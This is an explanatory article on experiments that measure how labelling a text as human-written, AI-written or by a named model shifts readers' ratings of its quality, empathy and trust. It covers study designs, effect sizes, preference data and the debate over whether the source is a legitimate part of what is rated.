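# How Telling Human Raters That a Text Is by AI, or by a Named Model, Changes Their Ratings

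## How source-label experiments work and how to read them

People often judge a text differently when they are told who or what wrote it. Source-label experiments measure that difference for text attributed to AI. A researcher shows readers a text, tells them that a person, an AI system or a particular AI model wrote it, and asks them to rate its quality, trustworthiness, empathy or some other property. Journalism scholars ran early versions in the 2010s, using sports and finance stories that software had generated from data. Others have since applied the method to medical answers, fiction, political messages and personal advice.

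The results matter to lawmakers who want AI text to be labeled, and to AI developers, who use human ratings to rank and train their models and want those ratings to reflect the answer rather than its stated source. Researchers disagree about what the results mean. Some see a bias that should be removed by hiding the source. Others hold that the source is a legitimate part of what readers judge, and still others find the label's effect small compared with the effect of the text.

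### One text, two labels

Todasco and Cesare (2026) ran nearly the simplest form of this experiment in *Know Your Author*. They had Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, write two stories of roughly 200 words. Some readers saw a story under the line "Author: J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", others saw the same story under Claude's name, and a third group saw no author line. Readers typically guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was credited to Taylor and six minutes when it was credited to Claude. The name affected their ratings much less. Averaged over creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories scored 4.72 out of 7 as Taylor's and 4.52 as Claude's, a gap that chance could easily produce among 254 readers.

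The word "source" has three meanings here. The *actual source* is the text's real author, which was Claude for all of these readers. The *stated source* is the author the experimenter names, truthfully or not. The *believed source* is the author the reader thinks wrote the text, regardless of the label.

Experimenters control a text's actual and stated source, but they can only ask participants which source they believe. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not identify the author line they had read minutes earlier. Participants who remember a label may still not believe it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written policy message, then asked those who had seen a label whether they believed it. The label was believed by 94.6% of those told that an expert AI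 model wrote the message and 89.3% of those falsely told that a human policy expert did.

A *label effect* is the difference in ratings of the same text when raters are told it came from different sources. If the AI label lowers the rating, the label effect is a *disclosure penalty*. A *source effect* is the difference in ratings between texts that have different actual sources but the same label. A study's design determines which of these effects it can measure.

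### What each design can measure

Todasco and Cesare held the text fixed and varied the label. Participants read identical words and are randomly assigned a label, so any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance. This design requires showing some participants a false label, and a researcher who uses texts from only one source can't measure the effect of the source itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises the second problem about earlier work on AI labels, which usually used only human-made items. *Know Your Author* has the same limitation with AI-written stories, since no participant read a story by a real J. Taylor.

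To measure the effects of source and label together, a researcher crosses actual source with stated source, so that human and AI texts each appear under both labels. Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016), in *Readers’ perception of computer-generated news*, set out the possible conditions in a grid of author (human or computer) by byline (a journalist, an algorithm or none). One earlier study had compared human and computer articles without bylines, and another had put both bylines on a computer's article, so neither could compare the effect of source with that of label. Graefe and colleagues tested all four combinations of author and named byline, with 986 participants in Germany. Readers rated articles with a journalist's byline slightly higher, whether a human or a computer had written them. The actual source made more difference, with the computer's articles rated more credible and more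 expert but less readable. Results for 2016 news software are a poor guide to the size of these effects for current models, but the grid is still useful for classifying studies.

Other researchers avoid false labels by hiding the source from one group and disclosing it truthfully to another. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023), 142 young adults rated 30 messages against vaping, half of them tweets by people and half generated by Bloom, an open language model. With the sources hidden, the AI messages averaged 4.31 on a five-point scale and the tweets 4.18. With true labels, the averages were 4.23 and 4.21. This design directly estimates the effect of labelling every text honestly, which is often the practical question. But it never puts the AI label on a human text, so we can't tell whether the label would have the same effect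 on human writing.

The problem gets worse when readers choose between two texts side by side. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 with advice from the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. The share of readers who preferred the columnist was 46.3% when the sources were hidden and 53.2% when both were named. Some of that difference of about seven points may be a penalty for GPT-4 and some a bonus for the columnist, but we can't tell how much is each from these two groups alone.

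In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers gave a text a *blind rating*, without information about its source, then learned that AI had generated or edited some percentage of it and gave it an *informed rating*. Comparing each reader's two ratings cancels out the difference between harsh and generous raters. It also makes the purpose of the study rather obvious, especially as readers had to explain in writing any change in their scores, and some people will change their scores in the way they think the experimenter wants.

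The mix of items matters as well, because rating items that all carry one label is a somewhat different task from rating items that carry two. The face study recounts an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all human-written, in which the AI label lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

All of these designs benefit from a group that sees no label, because comparing two labelled groups doesn't show which label changed the ratings. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) included such a group in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, a study of how people rate relationship advice written by humans and by GPT-4. GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 out of 5 for overall quality under a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 under an AI label. The AI label therefore lowered the score by about 0.17, while the human label raised it by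 about 0.05. These differences are tentative because the overall label effect missed the strict significance threshold the study had set. Gallegos and colleagues add a policy reason for comparing AI-labelled text with unlabelled text, which is that most labelling proposals would leave human text unlabelled.

Raters may still believe that an unlabelled text came from a human or an AI, however. In the unlabelled group of that same study, 39% thought a human wrote the message, 31% thought AI did and the rest were unsure. How a researcher removes the label can matter too. Todasco and Cesare deleted the whole author line, and the unlabelled stories scored lowest, at 4.37, though the difference was again within the range of chance. The absence of the line itself may have affected ratings as much as the loss of the information in it. The two researchers suggest a placeholder such as "Author: Anonymous",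 which would have kept the page looking the same.

### Effect sizes, main effects and interactions

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert differences into a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings scatter around their group's mean:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

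In the relationship-advice experiment, GPT-4's texts averaged 4.02 for quality and the human texts 3.58. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of about 1.1 points gives an effect size of d = 0.41. To make d easier to understand, Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends also reporting the probability that a random score from the higher group beats a random score from the lower one. For d = 0.41 that is about 61%, where 50% would mean no difference. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but Lakens calls these values arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with others in the same field. The obvious comparison here is with the effect of the label. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 when labeled as human and 3.91 when labeled as AI, a d of about 0.23, which is a little over half the source effect.

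A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the other. In a crossed experiment, the main effect of stated source is the label effect averaged over the human and AI texts. An *interaction* means that the size of one factor's effect depends on the other. If the AI label lowers the ratings of some texts more than others, that is a *label-by-text interaction*. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) found a hint of one among 366 readers of research blogs in eleven countries. They rated AI-generated blogs slightly below human ones, but disclosing the AI authorship offset almost all of the difference. Both findings were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

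The same change in ratings can appear as a main effect in one design and an interaction in another. Lim and Schmälzle found no main effect of disclosure because ratings of the AI messages fell by 0.08 and ratings of the human ones rose by 0.03, which nearly cancels in the average. The labels' effect appeared instead as an interaction between disclosure and source (p = 0.031), with the AI messages' lead shrinking from 0.13 to 0.02. If the experiment had put both true and false labels on the AI and human messages, a general preference for the human label would have appeared as a main effect of the label.

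### A worked example: chatbot and physician answers

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, ran a crossed experiment whose effects are large enough to follow by hand. Their material came from Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, who had taken 195 patients' questions from an online forum and compared the physicians' replies there with answers from ChatGPT. Ruben and colleagues drew 65 of the questions, with both answers to each. Every participant read one question and one answer, under a label that named either a physician or a chatbot, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 as if they were the patient. The analysis covers 1,454 people. (What the article calls the "perceived source" is the stated source.)

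| Mean rating | Chatbot answer, chatbot label | Physician answer, chatbot label | Physician answer, physician label | Chatbot answer, physician label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 2.33 | 2.58 | 3.65 |
| Quality | 3.94 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 4.19 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 2.76 | 3.12 | 3.94 |

For empathy, the source effect is the difference between ratings of the chatbot's and the physicians' answers under the same label. The chatbot's answers scored higher by 3.30 − 2.33 = 0.97 under the chatbot label and by 3.65 − 2.58 = 1.07 under the physician label, an average of about 1.0. The label effect is the difference between ratings of the same answers under the two labels. Ratings were lower under the chatbot label by 3.65 − 3.30 = 0.35 for the chatbot's answers and 2.58 − 2.33 = 0.25 for the physicians' answers, an average of 0.3. These two drops are similar, and the statistical test showed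 no interaction.

If every label were true, the chatbot would lead by 0.72 (3.30 against 2.58), which is the source effect minus the label effect. True labels therefore reduce the chatbot's lead by a little under a third but don't reverse it.

For quality, the source effect is about 0.9 and the label effect just under 0.2. The label matters more for trust, where the source effect is 0.82 and the label effect 0.36, so true labels cut the chatbot's lead to 0.46. Without an unlabelled group, it is impossible to tell how much of any label effect is a penalty for "chatbot" and how much is a bonus for "physician". A medical title could plausibly raise ratings on its own.

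The article's standardised effect sizes need more careful reading than its means. It reports a partial eta squared of 0.60 for the actual source and 0.17 for the stated one. This statistic is the share of variance a factor explains after excluding the variance explained by the other factors. The degrees of freedom show that the analysis used averages for about 60 questions, not ratings from 1,454 individuals. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between raters, so the 0.60 does not mean that the actual source accounts for 60% of how people rate empathy. Lakens shows how much such choices can affect the statistic, with a single pair of means that yields 0.26 if the scores come from separate people and 0.71 if they come from the same people.

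The headline figure of d = 0.56 for the chatbot's advantage in empathy also uses a special version of d, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences across questions. Dividing by the ordinary standard deviation would give about 0.83. The comparison also uses means of 3.25 and 2.60, a gap of 0.65, while the table shows a gap of 1.0. The unequal group sizes do not explain this discrepancy. Points on the five-point scale are the safest measure, though it is unclear whether the source effect is a full point or two-thirds of one. The label effect is smaller than either estimate.

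### Who was left in the sample

Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept 1,454. They excluded anyone who failed an attention question, could not summarise the patient's question, or misidentified the answer's supposed author. Those kept included 978 people who had seen the physician label and 476 who had seen the chatbot label. If random assignment had split participants evenly, nearly four in five were kept under the physician label and fewer than two in five under the chatbot label. One likely reason is that the instructions described a forum called AskDocs. A participant who skimmed past the label would probably guess "physician", which was correct only for people shown the physician label.

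Excluding people who fail a check given after they have seen the label weakens the inference about labels. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the exclusions can make them differ again. The people left under the chatbot label may be more careful readers than those left under the physician label, or more interested in AI, and either trait could raise or lower their ratings. Nakamura and Imai (2026) warn in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* that analysing only those who pass such checks can introduce substantial bias. The checks are also imperfect, since inattentive people can pass by luck and attentive people can fail by misreading the question.

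This risk mostly affects the label effect, which compares people across the two labels. The source effect is less exposed to it because it compares people under the same label, where the groups stayed nearly equal (246 and 230 under the chatbot label, 503 and 475 under the physician label). Unequal group sizes do not bias a result by themselves, but they reduce precision. Under the chatbot label, each answer had fewer than four raters on average. The 0.3 is best read as an estimate for people who noticed and remembered the label. The effect would probably be smaller on a website where many readers skim past the label.

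Studies in this field often exclude many participants. Festor and colleagues dropped 288 of 931 for misremembering their instructions, and ended with 218 people under the human label, 268 under the AI label and 155 with no label. Researchers can at least report results with and without the exclusions. When Gallegos and colleagues removed the 86 people who did not believe their label, the estimated difference in persuasion between the AI and human labels went from −1.04 to −1.82 points on a 100-point scale, with neither figure significant at the 5% level. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), on how people judge fallacious arguments under different labels, reports a similar reanalysis, because only 67.3% of participants shown an "AI+Human" label had identified it correctly. The findings on logical accuracy, confidence and trust held up, while those on overall evaluation changed somewhat. Nakamura and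 Imai offer a fuller remedy, a way to estimate the effect among people who actually took in the treatment, but it requires three checks with independent errors. Studies that hide the source face a related problem, and some use a *guess check*, which asks raters after they have rated the text who they think wrote it.

### From a choice to preference data

AI developers often ask raters to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring one. *Preference data* are records of these choices, or of scores, that developers use to rank or train models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual record as a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. It cautions that these are judgments and not ground truth, since a rater may favour an answer for its length or confident tone. A record in this form also doesn't show whether the rater knew which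 model wrote which answer.

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the choices into scores. It gives each answer, or each model, a score u, and the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Only the difference between the scores counts, and equal scores give 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions, including that choices do not depend on who the annotator is, and notes that they often do not hold in practice.

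Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. One was by the French writer Raymond Queneau, in English translation, and the other was by GPT-4. Blind raters chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.213, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.213)) = 0.553. Under true labels, the share fell to 47.8%, a score deficit of about 0.09. Because the passages were the same, the formula needs an added term for the label to account for the difference.

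A *reward model* predicts how people would score an answer. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, adjusting it until it scores preferred answers higher than rejected ones. Anything that swayed the original raters, including a label, can therefore affect the scores of answers no person has read. *Nemotron-Cascade* (NVIDIA, 2025) treats a reward model's score as a proxy for the quality of a response.

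## The view that labels bias ratings and should be hidden

Many researchers who measure label effects call them a bias. They seldom set out the reasoning in full, but it has four steps:

1. People who collect ratings of a text want to measure the text.
2. The text is identical under both labels.
3. The scores under the two labels differ.
4. The difference therefore can't come from the text, so it is measurement error.

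If this is right, the remedy is to collect blind ratings, because raters can't react to a label they never see.

More data will not cure this kind of error. A rating can be thought of as a sum:

rating = quality of the text + effect of the label + noise

Adding raters reduces the noise that their differing tastes and moods introduce into the average rating, but it doesn't reduce the label's effect, because the label pushes the average rater in the same direction every time. A publisher who polls ten times as many readers about a story labelled as AI-written gets a more precise average, but the label still biases it by the same amount.

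Experimenters can show raters identical texts under different labels and measure whether, and by how much, the scores differ. Researchers found such differences well before chatbots existed. In 1991 the psychologists Raymond Gibbs, Julia Kushner and Rob Mills credited the same metaphors either to a famous poet or to a computer program. According to Haverals and Martin, readers found the metaphors credited to the poet more meaningful and processed them faster. The 2016 German experiment on automated news found a small advantage for articles with a journalist's byline.

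In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), Li and colleagues studied how readers reacted to learning that a writer had used AI. They collected essays and stories after ChatGPT's release that people had written alone, with AI editing or with AI-generated text. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), a later paper on research summaries, disclosing the AI help lowered the average quality rating and made readers disagree more, since some were highly critical of AI-assisted text and others didn't mind it.

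In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested raters on rephrased texts, news summaries and persuasive writing. The raters could not tell human from AI texts in a blind test, yet they favoured texts labelled "Human Generated" over those labelled "AI Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%. Because they could not tell the texts apart, they had little except the label on which to base this preference.

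### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 preregistered experiments conducted between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. Participants read a short text, usually a poem or story by ChatGPT, and rated its quality, creativity, enjoyment or general appeal. The experimenters told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a person had, in most cases "a participant in a prior study". An anonymous survey participant lacks the prestige of a physician or a famous author, so this comparison is fairer to the AI than many others.

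The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary of the research for publishers, gives the pooled effect as d = 0.24 and reports a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. That is a small effect. If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who saw the human label would give the higher score about 57% of the time. But Raj and colleagues spent most of the project trying to remove the effect and found it very hard to do.

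The researchers first varied the text. Readers marked down both prose and poetry, and stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. Some details seemed to matter in one experiment but not in the next. For example, the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens the first time they were tested, but not the second. With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so findings that were repeated deserve more weight.

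Changing readers' view of the AI did no better at reducing the penalty. Reading an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities changed what some participants thought AI could do, but they penalised the AI label as much as everyone else. In another experiment, with 864 people, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger. Two repeats with about 900 people each found no such change.

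Presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI didn't help either. In the last experiment, the researchers asked 1,572 people to rate the appeal of five winning stories from a *Writer's Digest* competition. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the score by 0.393 and the collaboration label by 0.390. Because these stories had won prizes, weak writing by ChatGPT can't explain the lower scores in this experiment.

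The attempt most relevant to blinding was a change of instructions, because there would be no need to hide the label if raters could ignore it when asked. Raj and colleagues told some of 3,590 participants to judge a text on its artistry and others to judge it on its objective quality and coherence, and found no measurable difference in the penalty. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, takes this as a sign that the bias applies to practical evaluation as well as to reading for pleasure. That goes a little too far, because both groups rated how appealing the text was, on the same scale. A reader can find a text coherent but unappealing, so a stricter test would ask for a rating of coherence itself.

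Raj and colleagues think the AI label lowers ratings by making the writing seem less authentic. In eight experiments, they asked readers how authentic they found the text. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect came through perceived authenticity. The total effect was −0.327, of which −0.292 came through perceived authenticity. The remaining −0.034 was too small to distinguish from zero.

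This analysis can't show that readers rate a text lower because they find it less authentic, since the experiments didn't randomize how authentic readers found it. A reader who dislikes a story may call it inauthentic for that reason. Other measures, such as how much effort the text seemed to have taken, also accounted for the drop in some experiments. Raj and colleagues favour authenticity partly because it accounted for the drop every time they measured it. Even if they are right, the drop may not be an error, since some people regard authenticity as a legitimate part of a work's value.

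### Why the first draft found less

*Art-ificial Intelligence*, a March 2023 draft by Raj, Berg and Seamans, had given a different impression. In its first experiment, 1,383 people read a factual or fictional ChatGPT text about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. The AI label had no meaningful effect on their ratings. In a second experiment, with 1,342 people, the label lowered ratings of poems (d between 0.14 and 0.18), seemingly mostly those in the first person. The researchers suggested that readers object to AI writing when it imitates human experience.

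In the published article, they kept the poem experiment as the first of the sixteen. They treated the earlier experiment as a pilot and left it out of the average because it included nonfiction, though they report that including it gives a similar average. This explains why the headline changed, but not the pilot's result, because the label made no measurable difference to the fictional versions either. The result is unlikely to be bad luck, since an experiment of that size would detect an effect of d = 0.24 about 99% of the time. The topics may have mattered, or the fact that the pilot ran only months after ChatGPT's launch.

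A later test gave little support to the idea about human experience. Its 2,753 participants rated narrative prose lower when it was labelled as AI-written, whether it was in the first or the third person. There was only weak evidence that the label reduced enjoyment more for first-person prose.

All of these data are more than two years old, and the researchers leave open whether the penalty will last. Berg called it "sticky" in Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, but the same article notes that it could shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common. A newer experiment, described in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), suggests that the penalty still exists. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg put true and false labels on short stories for 1,682 participants, who rated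 the AI stories 6% higher for quality than the human ones and liked them most when they wrongly believed that a person had written them.

### Choosing between two texts

Enjoyment and appeal depend on the reader as well as the text. Haverals and Martin asked a style-matching question, which is more plainly about the text. Swapping the true labels for false ones still raised the share of people who chose GPT-4's passage over Queneau's from 47.8% to 61.5%, though the passages were the same.

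The Bradley–Terry formula puts the text and the label on one scale. Let u be the lead that GPT-4's passages have because of their text, and b the lead that a human label gives over an AI label. Converting the two percentages into leads gives:

swapped labels: u + b = 0.468

true labels: u − b = −0.088

Solving these gives u = 0.19 and b = 0.28, so the label affected choices more than the difference between the texts did. The blind group can be used to check this model, since its raters saw no labels and the lead should therefore be u alone. With a lead of 0.19, they should choose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, and they chose it 55.3% of the time. On average, then, the labels had roughly the effect that the bias view assumes, adding a fixed amount to an otherwise stable judgment.

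However, one label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the shift may reflect respect for a named, published author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels and found the same pattern, but only with AI models as judges.

People may also rely less on the label when they can check the text against a rule. One of the thirty styles was the lipogram, which here meant avoiding the letter "e". Queneau's translator did so, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. Under true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and when it carried the human label, only 6 of 33 did. The numbers are too small to show that the human label made people less likely to choose GPT-4's version, but it plainly didn't lead most of them to prefer it.

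Haverals and Martin also found that AI judges praised or criticized the same traits depending on the label. The judges called a dialect feature "authentic" when it was credited to a human and "exaggerated" when it was credited to an AI. The labels affected the AI judges more strongly than they affected people. The human participants made choices without giving reasons, so the study can't show whether they reinterpreted the passages in the same way.

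The effect looks much weaker for factual and practical questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) took 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as what started the Second World War. Their 846 participants chose between a human answer and one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama, and a randomly selected group could see the sources. People who saw the sources still preferred the AI answers, although the paper's full title continues "Until They Know It's AI".

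Knowing the source raised the log-odds of choosing the human answer by 0.109, or less than three percentage points in probability. This estimate is uncertain because Parshakov and colleagues calculated their margins of error by grouping participants by gender, and the method is unreliable with so few groups. A rough recalculation that treats the 3,206 choices as independent gives a standard error of about 0.08, so the shift could be due to chance. The unreliable margins of error also make it uncertain whether men and people with programming skills reacted more to the labels, as the study found. The AI answers were longer than the human ones, which may help explain their popularity but not any effect of the label, since both groups saw the same answers.

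### A penalty for AI or a bonus for humans

Raj and colleagues call their effect a penalty, but every experiment compared an AI label with a human one, so the 6.2% could include a bonus for human authors. An unlabelled group separates the two:

label effect = (human label − no label) + (no label − AI label)

The first bracket is the bonus for humans and the second is the penalty for AI.

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, concluded that labels raise ratings of human work rather than lower ratings of AI work. Ten professionals at a large consulting firm and ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote advertisements for five products and messages for five campaigns, some of them jointly. About 1,200 people then each rated texts of a single kind. Depending on their group, they were told nothing about who wrote the texts, given a general description of the possible sources, or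 told the true source of every text.

Without labels, readers' satisfaction averaged 5.29 out of 7 for the AI's texts and 4.93 for the professionals'. Naming the source raised satisfaction with the professionals' texts by 0.09, which was statistically significant, and lowered satisfaction with the AI's by 0.05, which was not. Readers also offered about 20% more money for the professionals' texts when they knew the source, while their offers for the AI's hardly changed.

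The money results support the title better than the satisfaction scores do. A change of −0.05 with a p-value of 0.35 is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.15 to a rise of about 0.05. The study is therefore not precise enough to rule out an AI penalty larger than the human bonus.

Zhang and Gosline also considered whether the professionals' credentials had impressed readers. They argue against this because readers who knew that experts had written some of the texts, but not which ones, gave no higher ratings. But those readers could not credit a particular text to an expert, so prestige could still explain the bonus for texts labeled "human expert". Like the anti-vaping study, the experiment never put an AI label on a human's text.

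The relationship-advice experiment with GPT-4's texts pointed the other way, with most of the gap coming from the AI label. The two results need not conflict, because the split depends on what readers assume when they see no label. Suppose that a share p of them assume a human author, that the rest assume an AI, and that each group rates the text as if it had seen the corresponding label. Then:

AI penalty = p × label effect

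human bonus = (1 − p) × label effect

If three-quarters of unlabelled readers assume a human author, three-quarters of the label effect will look like a penalty for AI. If most assume an AI author, most of the same effect will look like a bonus for humans. This is a simplification, since real readers are often unsure, but it means researchers need to ask the unlabelled group who they think wrote the text. It also means that as AI writing spreads, more of the effect could look like a human bonus, even if nobody's attitude changes.

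Hiding both labels removes the penalty for an AI label and the bonus for a human label, so the size of each hardly matters to someone who only wants to remove the label's influence. It matters more for a law that requires labels only on AI text, because the penalty alone may be much smaller than the full label effect.

### Does the rating have to measure only the text?

People who argue for hiding labels start from the claim that those who collect ratings want to measure the text. Whether that is true depends on what they ask. If they ask whether a passage avoids the letter "e", the author's identity is irrelevant. But Raj and colleagues asked people how much they enjoyed a story. A reader who enjoys it less because an AI wrote it, and rates it lower, is reporting her enjoyment accurately.

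It is harder to tell whether a label biases ratings of creativity, because the word can describe a finished text or how someone wrote it. The same is true of willingness to pay, because buyers often care where something came from.

Hiding the source can make readers understand a text less well. Haverals and Martin cite a 1997 study in which people understood the same satirical stories better when they knew what the author intended. For texts like these, blind ratings may be less accurate than labeled ones.

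Asking separate questions about the text and its creator might avoid some of the problem. Rae (2024), in *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, showed people human-written news, travel advice, health information and jokes, and credited each to a person, a person with AI help or an AI. When participants thought AI was involved, they felt more negatively about the creator and were less satisfied, but their judgments of the content did not change. When a study offers only one overall score, some raters may be using it to record their opinion of the creator. That opinion is useful to a publisher deciding whether to sell AI-written novels, but not to a developer who wants to know which of two answers is better written.

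## The view that the source is part of what is being rated

Some psychologists who study empathy reject the idea that a rating should measure only the text, which the argument for hiding labels assumes. They think that when people rate a message of sympathy, they are rating something another person did for them, and the wording is only part of it. A reader who learns that a machine produced the message has learned something about what she is rating, so she has good reason to change her score.

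Anat Perry, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is a leading defender of this view. She published it in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) and explained it to students in a lecture covered by The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). Perry argued that people value empathy partly because the other person gives something up to offer it. A friend who listens for an hour has given you some of her limited time and energy. Her kindness also suggests that you can trust her in the future. A chatbot will answer anyone at any hour and gives nothing up by doing so, so you can't infer the same things from its kind words.

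Perry divides empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is understanding what someone feels, affective empathy is sharing the feeling, and motivational empathy is caring about the person and wanting to help. She thinks AI can handle the understanding, since it can name an emotion and discuss it sensibly, but that it can't share the emotion or care about the person.

### The argument, step by step

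The same reasoning applies to other things people do with words, such as apologising or giving testimony. Its premises are:

1. To empathise, apologise or testify is to do something, and the words are one part of doing it.
2. Whether someone has done it depends on facts about that person, such as what she felt or saw, and whether she will answer for what she said.
3. Today's chatbots feel nothing and answer for nothing.
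4. The label tells the reader whether a person or a chatbot wrote the words.

The label is therefore evidence about what the reader is rating, and a lower score under an AI label can be correct. The argument doesn't establish how much lower the score should be.

An apology can contain all the right words and still lack much of what makes an apology. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) borrows Nick Smith's idea of a "categorical apology", in which the speaker, among other things, accepts responsibility for a wrong, recognises the victim as a moral agent and regrets the wrong unconditionally. A bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay" does almost none of this. A real apology can lack some items on Smith's list, but a chatbot's lacks so many that, on one reading, it is an apology in name only.

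People seem to reason similarly about apologies that a person writes with AI help. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes experiments in which participants read a message of thanks, blame or apology, sometimes with a note that AI had helped write parts of it. Participants treated messages with the note as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character.

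The point is simpler with testimony. "The brakes failed twice on the way down" is useful in a car review because someone was in the car. If a language model wrote the sentence without a witness's account to draw on, it is worthless as evidence, even if it happens to be true.

In medicine and therapy, the other person's reaction can be part of the help. *Why care resists coding* (2026) describes care as a relationship in which both people are vulnerable, and argues that current medical AI can't be answerable to a patient as a clinician is. *A bridge, not a destination* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, quotes a patient whose therapist was openly shocked by the patient's past: "The abject horror she had is what really started helping me heal." The patient credits the therapist's horror rather than her sentences, which a chatbot could also produce.

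### A condolence note and a recipe

Suppose your mother dies and an old friend sends a note that comforts you. A month later you learn that he typed one line into a chatbot and pasted the result. Most people would think less of the note, even though the words haven't changed. On Perry's account, this is because they had taken the note as a sign that the friend sat down and thought about their mother.

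Still, your friend did decide to write to you, and people have long sent cards with printed verses without anyone calling it fraud. Part of your disappointment may come from feeling deceived. If the note had begun "I couldn't find the words, so I asked ChatGPT," it might have lost less of its value.

The psychologist Mark Thornton interprets machine-written sympathy more favorably. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he describes it as "a synthesis of human empathy", because language models learn from what many people have written to comfort one another. That may explain why the words are good, but it doesn't fix what is wrong with the note, since none of those people were thinking about your mother.

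Suppose you have baked flatbread from a recipe several times, it has always worked, and you then learn that a language model wrote the recipe. That shouldn't change your answer if someone asks whether the recipe is correct, because your results are better evidence than the recipe's source.

An AI label is a fair reason to doubt a recipe you haven't tried, because a cook who publishes a recipe has usually made the dish and a language model never has. But the label is only a substitute for a test, so it stops mattering once you have made the dish. A condolence note can't be tested this way, because rereading it will not show whether anyone was sorry.

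Some recipes also contain personal testimony. "My grandmother made this every Sunday" is false if there was no grandmother, even if the bread is good. So the source can matter to one question about a text, such as whether its testimony is true, but not to another, such as whether the recipe works.

Ratings of medical advice partly fit this pattern. In the first experiment of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), with about 1,050 participants, advice scored lower for empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. The label made no difference to ratings of comprehensibility. Readers can judge that from the text, but they can't easily tell from it whether the advice is sound or whether the adviser cared.

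But advice credited to a human working with AI scored no better than advice credited to AI alone. If readers mainly wanted a person who cared and would answer for the advice, they should have rated the first kind higher. They may have imagined a doctor who barely looked at the advice, or just disliked the mention of AI.

### Nine studies of AI-written sympathy

If Perry is right that people mark AI replies down because nobody felt anything or cared, the label should matter most for replies that express feeling or care and least for replies that only show understanding.

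Rubin, Li, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested this and several related ideas in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the basic experiment, the researchers told some participants that an AI would reply to them and others that another participant would. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, prompted to show all three components of empathy.

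Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that the 725 participants in the first study rated replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them (d = 0.34). The difference was larger for a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust (d = 0.43). Both effects were larger than the average of 0.24 in the sixteen creative-writing experiments.

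The label also affected how participants felt. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that people who believed a human had replied felt more comforted, validated, happy and understood, and less disturbed, angry, distressed or annoyed. Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern with longer and shorter replies, different response delays and different language models.

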